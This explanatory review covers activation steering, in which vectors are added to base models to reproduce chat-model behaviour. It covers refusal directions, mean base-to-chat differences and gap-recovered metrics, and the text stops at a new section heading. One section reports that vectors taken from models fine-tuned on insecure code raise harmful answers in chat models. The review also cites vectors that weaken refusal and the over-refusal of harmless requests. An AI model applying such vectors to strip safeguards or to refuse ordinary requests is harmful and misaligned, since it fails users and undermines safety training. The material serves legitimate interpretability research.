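# Reproducing chat model behavior by steering base models with activation differences

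## Base models, chat models and steering vectors

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A chat model, also called an instruct model, is the same network after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. That further training changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Activation steering doesn't change the weights. It adds a vector to the values the network computes while it runs. Several groups of researchers have used steering to make a base model behave like its chat counterpart. How well this works is evidence about what the further training does. If adding one vector is enough, the further training mostly activated something the network had already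 learned in pretraining.

Base models and chat models can respond very differently to the same prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced four more requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 was predicting how such a line would continue on a random web page. On a page of exercises, one exercise often follows another.

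Newer base models behave similarly. In the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), faculty gave the base version of Ministral-3-8B the prompt "List three causes of World War I", and it generated a page from a homework-help site, complete with user IDs and timestamps. But they gave the base model the bare prompt and used the instruct model with its chat template, the fixed tokens that mark user and assistant turns. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the template can end with a marker that tells the model an assistant message comes next. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the input rather than the weights, and a steering experiment has to control for this difference in input. That is not always easy, because some base models can't handle a chat template. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B copes with its template, while the base version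 of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeats the instruction or produces nonsense.

Before these experiments, OpenAI had suggested that the training of InstructGPT "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is a decent reason to expect little new knowledge, but a much weaker reason to expect a simple change, since a short training run can still alter a network in complicated ways.

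### The parts of assistant behavior

"Acting like an assistant" covers several habits, and steering can produce one of them without the others:

- answering the request instead of continuing the text;
- obeying constraints on the form of the answer, such as valid JSON, at most three sentences, or a word to leave out;
- ending the turn, which means emitting a special end token when the answer is complete and not going on to write the user's next message;
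- speaking as an AI, for instance when a user asks the model who it is;
- refusing some requests.

Base models already show some assistant behavior when the text sets it up. After "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" a base model may well write "Paris", because that is how such a text continues. Constraints on form are harder, since the model has to get both the content and the format right. Refusing even conflicts with answering. OpenAI warned in 2022 that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. A single score for "assistant behavior" could therefore mostly reflect the easy parts.

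### The residual stream and the steering formula

All these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of what the earlier layers have contributed. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vector has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

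Steering alters the residual stream partway through the stack:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, $v$ is the steering vector, with the same number of entries as $h$, and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the steering strength. The remaining layers run as usual, but on $h'$ instead of $h$. The change also affects later token positions, because attention in each layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones.

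Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced this form of the technique in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and named it activation addition. They ran a model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it continued unrelated text. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

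Researchers choose the formula's settings, such as the layer, in very different ways. Turner and colleagues report that middle layers work best in general, although their own wedding vector had the strongest effect at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, test a range of layers on held-out prompts and keep the best one, provided the text stays fluent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds the vector at two to four neighboring layers at once.

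The token positions steered vary just as much. Stolfo and colleagues steer every position. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steer only the positions after the user's prompt. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* applies steering to the prompt and the next three decoding steps, so steering can affect the rest of the answer only through tokens the model has already processed or generated.

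Strength is the most awkward setting because a value of $\alpha$, such as 3, means little unless the length of $v$ is also known. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, address this by scaling the vector to the average length of the residual stream at that layer. Steering too strongly ruins the text. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) cites six earlier papers for the claim that steering methods are sensitive to their settings and prone to this "oversteering".

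*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why small changes in steering strength can matter so much. On this account, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a concept, such as a persona, whatever the input, and examples in the prompt add evidence to the same total. Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds. If a behavior's log-odds start at −4, it appears about 2% of the time. Adding 4 raises that to 50%, and adding 8 raises it to 98%. The paper's fitted model predicted held-out probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of yes-or-no persona questions. These are narrow tests on a chat model, so applying the account to a base model learning a whole manner of conversation takes some extrapolation.

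### Where the vector comes from

Experiments on base models differ most in the source of $v$.

The most direct method is to run the base model and the chat model on the same texts, subtract, and average:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_{\text{chat}}(x_i) - h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\right]$$

The steering vector is the mean difference between the chat model's activations and the base model's. Once it has been computed, generation needs only the base model. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense because the chat model started as a copy of the base, so a direction in the residual stream plausibly still represents much the same thing in both. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* builds its vectors this way, from a fine-tuned model and its base. This way of obtaining steering vectors is fairly recent. When Turner and colleagues tabulated earlier work,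 they marked activation vectors obtained from fine-tuning differences "N/A", though researchers had already done the equivalent with weights.

To compute a contrast vector, researchers run a single model, the chat model, on two kinds of input or response and subtract one average activation from the other. Harmful and harmless requests give the refusal direction, and prompts with and without an instruction give a vector for that instruction. Researchers then add the vector to the *base* model and no longer need to run the chat model. A contrast vector is more selective than the base-to-chat difference, which combines everything that training changed on average. The method assumes that the base model's later layers will respond to a direction found in the chat model, which may not hold. If they do respond, that suggests pretraining had already produced the mechanisms that respond to that direction.

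Researchers can also train the steering vector instead of computing it from a chat model. They freeze the base model's weights and use gradient descent to adjust $v$ until the steered model predicts example conversations well. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* uses this method to obtain one vector for every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base. No chat model takes part in generation. A trained vector shows that steering can produce the behavior, but its effect need not resemble the change that ordinary chat training makes.

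Gated steering uses a set of vectors and a rule that determines, at each token, whether to add a vector and which one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that depends on a thinking model, a model tuned to write out its reasoning before it answers. Where the base model and the thinking model predict different next tokens, the thinking model's activations select one of 5 to 15 vectors, and a small trained network sets the strength. The thinking model therefore has to run alongside the base model throughout generation, and it may be partly responsible for good answers. A rule that used only the base model's activations would not need the thinking model, if someone could find such a rule that worked.

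### Gap recovered

To compare experiments on different tests, it helps to express a result as a share of the distance between the two original models:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{steered base score} - \text{base score}}{\text{tuned model score} - \text{base score}}$$

If the base model scores 20%, the chat model 80% and the steered base model 50%, steering has recovered 30 of 60 points, or half the gap.

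Recovery can be below 0% or above 100%. On 1,000 mathematics problems, Venhoff and colleagues used steering to raise a small base model's score from 28.8% to 39.2%. Its tuned counterpart scored 38.5%, so recovery was about 107%. A gain of 10.4 points was enough for this because the gap between the two models was only 9.7 points. On the same problems, steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 30.2% to 26.6%. Its tuned counterpart scored 95.8%, so recovery was −5.5%.

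The denominator also depends on how much effort went into prompting the unsteered base model. In the example above, if a better prompt raises the base model's score from 20% to 40%, the same steered score of 50% recovers only 10 of 40 points, a quarter of the gap, even though the steering is the same. In 2022, OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 given a prefix meant to put it into an instruction-following mode, and human raters still preferred InstructGPT. Since the measure compares only scores, a steered model could recover the whole gap while getting different questions right than the chat model does.

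### Three claims of different strength

"A vector turns a base model into an assistant" can mean several things. For any text $x$ and token position $t$, the difference between the two models' activations at a given layer splits into an average and a remainder:

$$h_{\text{chat}}(x,t) - h_{\text{base}}(x,t) = v + r(x,t)$$

The strongest claim is that a *fixed shift* is enough, meaning that adding the same vector at every position of every conversation, and ignoring $r$, reproduces the chat model's behavior. The shift may differ from the average $v$ and vary between layers, but it cannot depend on the input. A weaker claim is that *a few directions* are enough, with amounts that vary from token to token. The change is then still low-dimensional, but something has to set the amounts, and that mechanism could contain most of what the chat model learned. The weakest claim is that some *input-dependent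 correction* works. With no limit on the correction, this is nearly trivial, because adding the exact difference at the last layer copies the chat model's result. The claim becomes interesting only if a simple rule can compute the correction without the chat model.

For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues steer along a single direction $u$ of length 1 but recompute the strength at each position as $\alpha = \bar{z} - h^{\top}u$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average component along $u$ on prompts that contain the instruction. After steering, the component along $u$ equals $\bar{z}$ everywhere, and a position where it already equaled $\bar{z}$ is unchanged. The method therefore adds a varying amount of one direction rather than a fixed shift.

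Adding the same vector on every prompt can still produce different answers, such as one about the Moon and another about 1914, because the later layers still process the prompt. Refusal is harder to reproduce because an assistant has to decline some requests and answer the rest. According to Bigelow and colleagues, a constant vector adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusal for every request. If a base model's log-odds start at −2 for a harmful request and −10 for a harmless one, adding 6 yields refusal rates of about 98% and 2%, which is close to what a developer wants. If they start at −4 for both, no constant vector can make the model refuse the harmful request more often than the harmless one.

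## Adding the average difference between a tuned model and its base

If adding a fixed shift to a base model's activations is enough to turn it into an assistant, the obvious shift to try is the average difference between the chat model's activations and the base model's. Computing it takes only the two models and some text, without gradient descent or choosing which behavior to isolate. But averaging discards how the difference varies from one input to the next, which may be most of what matters for refusal.

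### Computing the vector

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* averages the differences over token positions within each prompt, then averages the results across prompts. This gives every prompt equal weight, whereas a single average over all tokens would count a 500-token prompt ten times as much as a 50-token one. The average includes only tokens from the prompt, not from any answer. The researchers add the resulting vector at the same layer it came from.

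The vector is an average over a set of texts, so it depends on which texts are used. Tuning may change the activations quite differently on web pages than on user requests. If the prompts include a chat template, part of the difference may also come from how the chat model processes the template's special tokens.

### How much the average leaves out

Write $d(x)$ for the difference between the two models' activations on an input $x$, meaning a text and a position in it. As before, $d(x) = v + r(x)$, the average plus a remainder. The remainder averages to zero, so the cross term drops out when we square and average:

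$$\mathbb{E}|d|^2 = |v|^2 + \mathbb{E}|r|^2$$

The share of the mean square that the average explains is therefore

$$\frac{|v|^2}{\mathbb{E}|d|^2}$$

Suppose there are only two inputs, with differences $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$. Their average is $(3, 0)$, which has a squared length of 9. Each difference has a squared length of 25, so the average explains 36% of the mean squared length. A share near 100% would mean that training moved every activation by almost the same vector. If all the differences have equal length, the share is also the average cosine similarity between two of them drawn at random with replacement, so it measures how similar their directions are.

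A high share would still not prove that adding $v$ reproduces the chat model, because squared length counts every direction equally, while the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. A small remainder could determine whether the model refuses, and a large one could barely affect the next token. The share is worth computing, but only running the steered model can show whether it behaves like the chat model.

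### Adding the vector at one layer or at several

The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers add to it, so the average difference at a late layer already includes the differences from earlier layers. Adding the average difference at every layer would therefore count the earlier ones more than once.

Suppose the two models' activations differ along one coordinate by 1 after layer 10, 2 after layer 11 and 3 after layer 12. Adding only the layer-12 vector gives the base model the right shift, 3. Adding all three vectors gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because all three include the change from layer 10 and two include the change from layer 11. The shift is too large even if the layers in between don't react to it.

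One remedy is to steer at a single layer. Another is to add only the part of the difference that is new at each layer, which is 1 each time in this example. That can still overshoot, because the base model's layers may respond to the first shift much as the chat model's layers do, which already produces some of the later change.

### A worked example with refusal

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one coordinate of the residual stream controls refusal, and a model refuses whenever that coordinate exceeds 4. On harmful requests, the coordinate averages 2 in the base model and 8 in the chat model. On harmless requests, it averages 0 in both. In every case, the values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.

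Training moved harmful requests by 6 on average and harmless ones by 0. With equal numbers of both, the mean difference is 3.

| Model | Average on harmful requests | Average on harmless requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 0 | 16% | 2% |
| Base, shifted by 3 | 5 | 3 | 69% | 31% |
| Base, shifted by 6 | 8 | 6 | 98% | 84% |
| Chat | 8 | 0 | 98% | 2% |

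Adding the average difference shifts harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, so the distance between their averages stays at 2, compared with 8 in the chat model. Doubling the steering strength makes the model refuse harmful requests as often as the chat model does, but it then refuses most harmless requests too. Changing the mix of texts used to compute the average doesn't help either. If only one request in ten is harmful, the average difference falls to 0.6, and the steered model refuses about 24% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones.

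When harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the best constant shift is 3. It raises the share of correct decisions from 57% to 69%, compared with 98% for the chat model, so steering recovers about 30% of the gap. If only harmful requests were tested, steering would appear to recover 65% of it. A steered model's refusal score therefore means little without the matching score on harmless requests.

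Because the later layers are nonlinear, the same added vector can affect harmful and harmless requests differently. If the base model represents harmfulness somewhere outside this coordinate, a later layer might combine that information with the shift and react strongly to harmful requests but hardly at all to harmless ones. Finding out whether a real base model does this requires experiments, because it can't be derived from the arithmetic at the steered layer.

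### Results from narrowly fine-tuned models

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests the average difference on six models. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow unsafe task, in this case answering programming requests with insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned each model on this task, computed the average difference on 6,000 of the programming requests with the answers removed, and added it to the original model at strength 3. The paper calls the original models "base", but they refuse almost every harmful request, so they are evidently chat models. The experiment therefore modifies an existing assistant rather than creating one from a base model.

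On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the researchers counted answers that were both harmful and reasonably coherent, with another language model as the judge:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
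| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The vector has a strong effect, even though it comes from programming requests unrelated to most of the harmful requests in the test. But the steered models don't behave like the fine-tuned ones. They all give more harmful answers, more than twice as many for Qwen2.5-32B. For Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers on this test, but the vector raised it. (On a second test, HEx-PHI, fine-tuning raised the rate for both.) The fine-tuned models also tend to add unrequested code to their harmful answers, and steering loses much of this effect. For Qwen3.5-27B, the score for unrequested code was 40 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 11 under steering.

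The steering strength probably explains part of this. In the main setup for Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers add a vector at each of four neighboring layers, with strength 3. If the four vectors are nearly the same, which is likely for neighboring layers, the residual stream receives about twelve times the average difference. In a sweep of strengths on this model, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at strength 1 and peaked at 37.4% at 2.5. It fell to zero at 5, but only because most of the text was incoherent, with just 4 of 313 answers coherent enough to count. The sweep also gives 12.8% at strength 3, where the main results give 23.3%, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

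The low rate at strength 1 is the most informative result for the fixed-shift claim. That setting should come closest to the fine-tuned model's own activations, yet it produces almost none of the behavior. The steering covers only the prompt and the next three decoding steps, so it isn't a complete test of the claim. Still, the experiment shows only that an amplified average difference can cause harmful behavior, which is a much weaker result than reproducing the fine-tuned model.

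Any strong push might also have the same effect, whatever its direction. The paper cites earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusal. But vectors from models that the researchers fine-tuned on *secure* code didn't produce comparable increases, so the results are unlikely to be only a side effect of disturbing the model.

### Why chat training may be different

No published experiment appears to add the mean base-to-chat difference to a general base model and measure both instruction following and refusal. The closest evidence comes from research on what the difference contains, which gives some reason to doubt that the narrow results carry over.

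*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. The researchers averaged the activation difference between each model and its base over 10,000 random web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. They then added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary chat prompts, and the answers became more like the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes wrote something like a baking manual. But for broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training, they found "minimal or no detectable traces".

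Their explanation is that every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that topic all the time, whatever the input. The average difference captures this constant representation. To test the idea, they replaced the component of three fine-tuned models' activations along the average difference with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary pretraining text improved in two, as one would expect if the models had overfitted. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten training examples made a clear difference, and with two per example, steering had almost no more effect than the baseline.

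Chat training uses examples on a huge range of subjects, so on this account a constant shift has much less to represent. Minder and colleagues also compared true base models with narrowly fine-tuned chat models. The difference then included the effects of both chat training and the narrow fine-tuning, yet an AI agent inspecting it could still identify the narrow topic about as well as before. The narrow fine-tuning seems to have left a stronger trace in the average difference than all of chat training did.

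Despite this result, a mean base-to-chat difference computed over user requests might still push a base model toward answering them. The researchers averaged over the opening tokens of web pages, steered the tuned model, and looked for recognizable content. Chat examples all share a format and a manner more than a topic.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) offers a small test within the usual training sequence. It compares a model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, with the same model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which is training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The later model had picked up a habit of complying with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distractor. The researchers took the later model's average activations on its new response and subtracted the earlier model's average activations on the old response. This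 vector mixes two things, which become visible if we add and subtract the earlier model's activations on the new response:

$$a_1(\text{new}) - a_0(\text{old}) = \big[a_1(\text{new}) - a_0(\text{new})\big] + \big[a_0(\text{new}) - a_0(\text{old})\big]$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the earlier and later models' average activations. The first bracket is the difference between the models on the same text, which is the kind of vector this section covers. The second is a contrast vector from a single model. Adding the whole vector to the earlier model raised its rate of harmful responses from near zero to 19%, while adding the contrast vector alone raised it to 29%. The two vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the layer. So the difference between the models contributed nothing useful here and may have weakened the effect. However,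 this result covers only one behavior, and the setup wasn't designed to measure the first bracket by itself.

Comparing which texts produce similar activations in each model could show how much of chat training is a constant shift. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models. For each text and layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations, then compared these lists between models. Layers at corresponding depths tended to give similar lists, even in models from different companies. For one text, the lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had seven texts in common.

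Such a comparison between a base model and its chat version would mostly detect the remainder $r(x)$, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the Euclidean distances between them, and therefore the lists, unchanged. (Wolfram and Schein use cosine distance, which a fixed shift can alter somewhat.) The two models could plausibly agree on web text and diverge in the late layers on instructions. If so, an average difference over web text would miss most of the change, and an average over instructions would leave a large remainder. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B allow for this possibility by correcting the base model's activations token by token.

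### Preference training as a shift along one direction

There is also a theoretical argument that part of chat training should look like a fixed shift. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) presents it and credits it to Raina and colleagues (2025). The argument concerns DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

A language model scores each possible next token $y$ by multiplying the final hidden state $h(x)$, the last layer's vector at the latest position, with a fixed output vector $e_y$ for that token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

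$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = h(x) \cdot e_y - \log \sum_k \exp\big(h(x) \cdot e_k\big)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every $y$. When we compare a preferred token $y^+$ with a rejected token $y^-$, it cancels:

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

The most direct way to favor the preferred token is to move $h(x)$ along $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, a direction that doesn't depend on the prompt. If training does roughly this on every example, then $h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha d^*$, with the same direction $d^*$ for all prompts.

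The equation is exact, but it applies only to a single next-token comparison between a fixed pair of tokens. Real preference data compares whole answers, and for those the equation holds only at the position where the two answers first diverge, because after that each answer has its own context. The pair of tokens also changes from example to example, and the direction changes with it. Jafari and colleagues note that the equation alone doesn't imply a common direction, which depends on a further approximation by Raina and colleagues.

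The approximation could fail badly for refusal. A developer might prefer an answer that begins with "Sorry" over one that begins with "Sure" when the request is harmful, and the reverse when it is harmless. These two examples push the hidden state in exactly opposite directions, so with equal numbers of each the average push is zero. A preference that applies everywhere, such as for a polite tone or a tidy layout, doesn't cancel out in this way. The argument is therefore more convincing for an assistant's general manner than for its decisions about individual requests.

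### When averaged vectors are unreliable

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looks for ways to predict these failures, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The paper uses contrast vectors computed within Llama 2 7B Chat, so applying its results to base-to-chat differences is an extrapolation, though both methods average many activation differences into one vector.

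He found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. The first predictor is closely related to the share of the mean square that the average explains. The second is relevant to the refusal example, where the base model's two groups overlap heavily because their averages are only one standard deviation apart.

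Before generating any text, researchers could use a base model and its chat version to check whether the differences on harmful and harmless requests agree in direction, and whether the base model clearly separates the two kinds of request along $v$. If either check fails, steering with the average is unlikely to give selective refusal. Braun also found that different styles of training prompt gave vectors with distinct directions but similar overall performance, so two groups could compute noticeably different vectors for the same pair of models without either making a mistake.

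How well an average difference works also depends on the type of behavior. Jafari and colleagues trained a steering method whose effect can vary with the context, and compared its average effect with ordinary contrast vectors for 150 concepts. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as switching the language or the output format, than for changes that depend on context, such as how a text develops an argument. If base-to-chat differences follow the same pattern, adding the average should reproduce an assistant's style and format better than its choice of which requests to refuse.

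## Using a chat model's refusal direction to make a base model refuse

The refusal direction is a contrast vector that targets a single behavior, unlike the average base-to-chat difference. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that adding this vector makes chat models refuse even harmless requests. If it also makes a base model refuse, chat training didn't have to build that ability from scratch.

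### Computing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues put each request into the chat template and record the residual stream at the template tokens that follow it. These tokens are the same for every request. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, who use the same method, explain that activations there contain less about the request's particular subject and that the model is preparing to write the first token of its answer. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the candidate direction is

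$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_i^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful requests and $S$ the set of harmless ones. With five positions and 32 layers, this gives 160 candidates. The researchers keep the one that best controls refusal on held-out requests. They discard candidates that change the model's predictions on harmless requests too much, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another). To induce refusal, they add the chosen vector at every token position, but only at the layer it came from.

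Strength 1 is a natural choice in the chat model because adding the vector at that strength moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one, at the layer and position where the researchers computed the vector. This isn't guaranteed in the base model, whose average activations may be different, so researchers have to find a suitable strength by trial.

### The direction is present in base models

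Arditi and colleagues also checked whether base models represent the chat model's refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through base models and their chat versions, and measured how strongly the activations pointed along that direction. The results were similar for base and chat models, so pretraining had already separated the two kinds of request along this direction.

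Even if the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests in a base model, that doesn't show that the model acts on the direction. Requests for a bomb recipe and a cake recipe tend to appear in different places and continue differently, so telling them apart helps a model predict text. A base model could represent that difference without any later layer turning it into a refusal.

What Arditi and colleagues saw in the base models could well have been mostly harmfulness rather than refusal. Researchers compute the refusal direction by contrasting a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The model refuses most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so the contrast combines "this request is harmful" with "I am going to refuse". *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) cites later research which found that chat models encode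 harmfulness and refusal separately. Settling the question requires a causal test, in which researchers add the direction to a base model and count refusals.

### How often base models refuse without steering

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They first measured how often base models refuse without steering, using 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection. They compared three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, with their chat versions (Vicuna in LLaMA's case). They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

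| Models | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base, average | 48% | 3% |
| Chat, average | 90% | 3% |

So the base models already refused about half of the harmful requests, and they did so selectively. This was a surprise at the time, since many researchers had assumed that models only learn to refuse during chat training. (The authors later added that Qi and colleagues had reported refusals by two other base models earlier in 2024.)

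The prompts all presented the request as part of a conversation with an assistant. For Qwen, the researchers used the normal chat template. Gemma's base model couldn't handle its own template, so they changed the responder's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. For LLaMA, they used the plain labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". They left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes how the assistant behaves, because the base model might have picked up the behavior from it.

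In a conversation like this, a refusal is a plausible continuation after a harmful request. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that the model would probably write a "henchman" as less scrupulous than an "assistant". The wording of the prompt can greatly change the refusal rate. In the same discussion, one of the post's authors reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model with well-documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests with plain labels. It refused all of them with Vicuna's system prompt, even though that prompt specifies only helpful, detailed and polite answers. Kissane and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the exact rates.

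Some base models may also have seen a lot of assistant behavior in pretraining, so finding a refusal mechanism in them is weaker evidence of what models learn from ordinary web text. Commenters noted that Qwen2's developers mixed instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into its pretraining data, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. These models also came out after ChatGPT, so their web data could contain ChatGPT's refusals.

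LLaMA 1 7B's web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. ChatGPT transcripts in training data therefore can't explain all refusals by base models, though they may explain why Qwen's and Gemma's refusals sound so much like a chat model's.

### Adding the chat model's direction

Kissane and colleagues computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in both the chat models and the base models. They added each direction to the base model at one layer and all token positions, with an adjustable strength. The steered base models refused over 88% of the harmful requests. Directions from the base and chat models produced slightly different wording but broadly similar answers.

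Steering raises the base models' refusal rate from 48% to 88%, close to the chat models' 90%. This closes about 95% of the gap, but that figure is only approximate because the 48% and 90% averages include LLaMA, while the main steering results are for Qwen and Gemma.

The result shows that the base model's later layers respond to the chat model's direction by refusing, which the earlier check had left open. But a vector can cause a behavior that the model usually produces in another way. A separate test suggested that Qwen's and Gemma's unsteered refusals depend on the direction, while LLaMA's don't, or at least not on that direction alone. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma but had changed LLaMA more deeply. They caution that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, which might explain the difference.

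### Refusing harmless requests

Kissane and colleagues also steered the base models on harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and could make them refuse those too. This is evidence that the direction causes refusal, but refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is a failure if the goal is to reproduce an assistant.

In Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering, a vector adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behavior on every input, which allows a rough estimate of over-refusal. Raising refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 88% means adding about 2.1 to the log-odds. The same shift would raise a 3% refusal rate on harmless requests to about 20%. This estimate assumes that all requests of one kind start with the same log-odds, so it can't replace a measurement.

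If it is right, and if harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the unsteered base models decide correctly about 73% of the time, the steered ones 84% and the chat models 94%. Steering recovers about 55% of the gap between the base and chat models, compared with 95% when only harmful requests count. This is still better than in the worked example with the refusal coordinate, because these base models already separate the two kinds of request fairly well.

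Stronger steering can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the same model, which raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Because the vector came from the base model, this result doesn't measure transfer from the chat model, but it shows how unselective a refusal vector can be.

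Over-refusal may not be inevitable. Siu and colleagues report that they steered weakly aligned models toward safer behavior with little increase in false refusals. However, they weren't trying to turn base models into assistants, and a model with even weak safety training may be better than a base model at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Refusal-like text

A model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. When Kissane and colleagues steered LLaMA 1 7B with the direction from its own activations, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which they call "incompetent refusals". Even without steering, LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long, moralizing explanations.

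Arthur Conmy, a co-author of *Base LLMs refuse too*, offered a possible explanation in its comments. Sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common on the internet. A base model may have learned to refuse mostly from text by people who really couldn't help, and a steering vector could make it produce similar text. However, the unsteered base models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so general confusion can't explain most of their refusals. Something about the harmful requests must have triggered them, even when the stated reason was incompetence. This evidence no longer applies once steering makes a model refuse harmless requests as well.

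Counting stock phrases doesn't distinguish these cases. Du and colleagues' list includes "I don't" and "I am unable to", so an answer beginning "I don't know how to do that" counts as a refusal whether the user asked for explosives or a sonnet.

Phrase counts also miss refusals that don't use the listed phrases, such as "Here's why I cannot help", an example from Siu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues labeled a reasoning model's answers to 50 harmful requests by hand and found that phrase matching detected only 36% of the refusals. A language model trained to judge safety detected 84% but mistook 12% of the non-refusals for refusals. The error may be smaller for models that nearly always refuse in the same words. Kissane and colleagues read completions to check their count and expected it to miss some refusals, especially from the base models, whose wording varies more.

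### Transfer from the base model to the chat model

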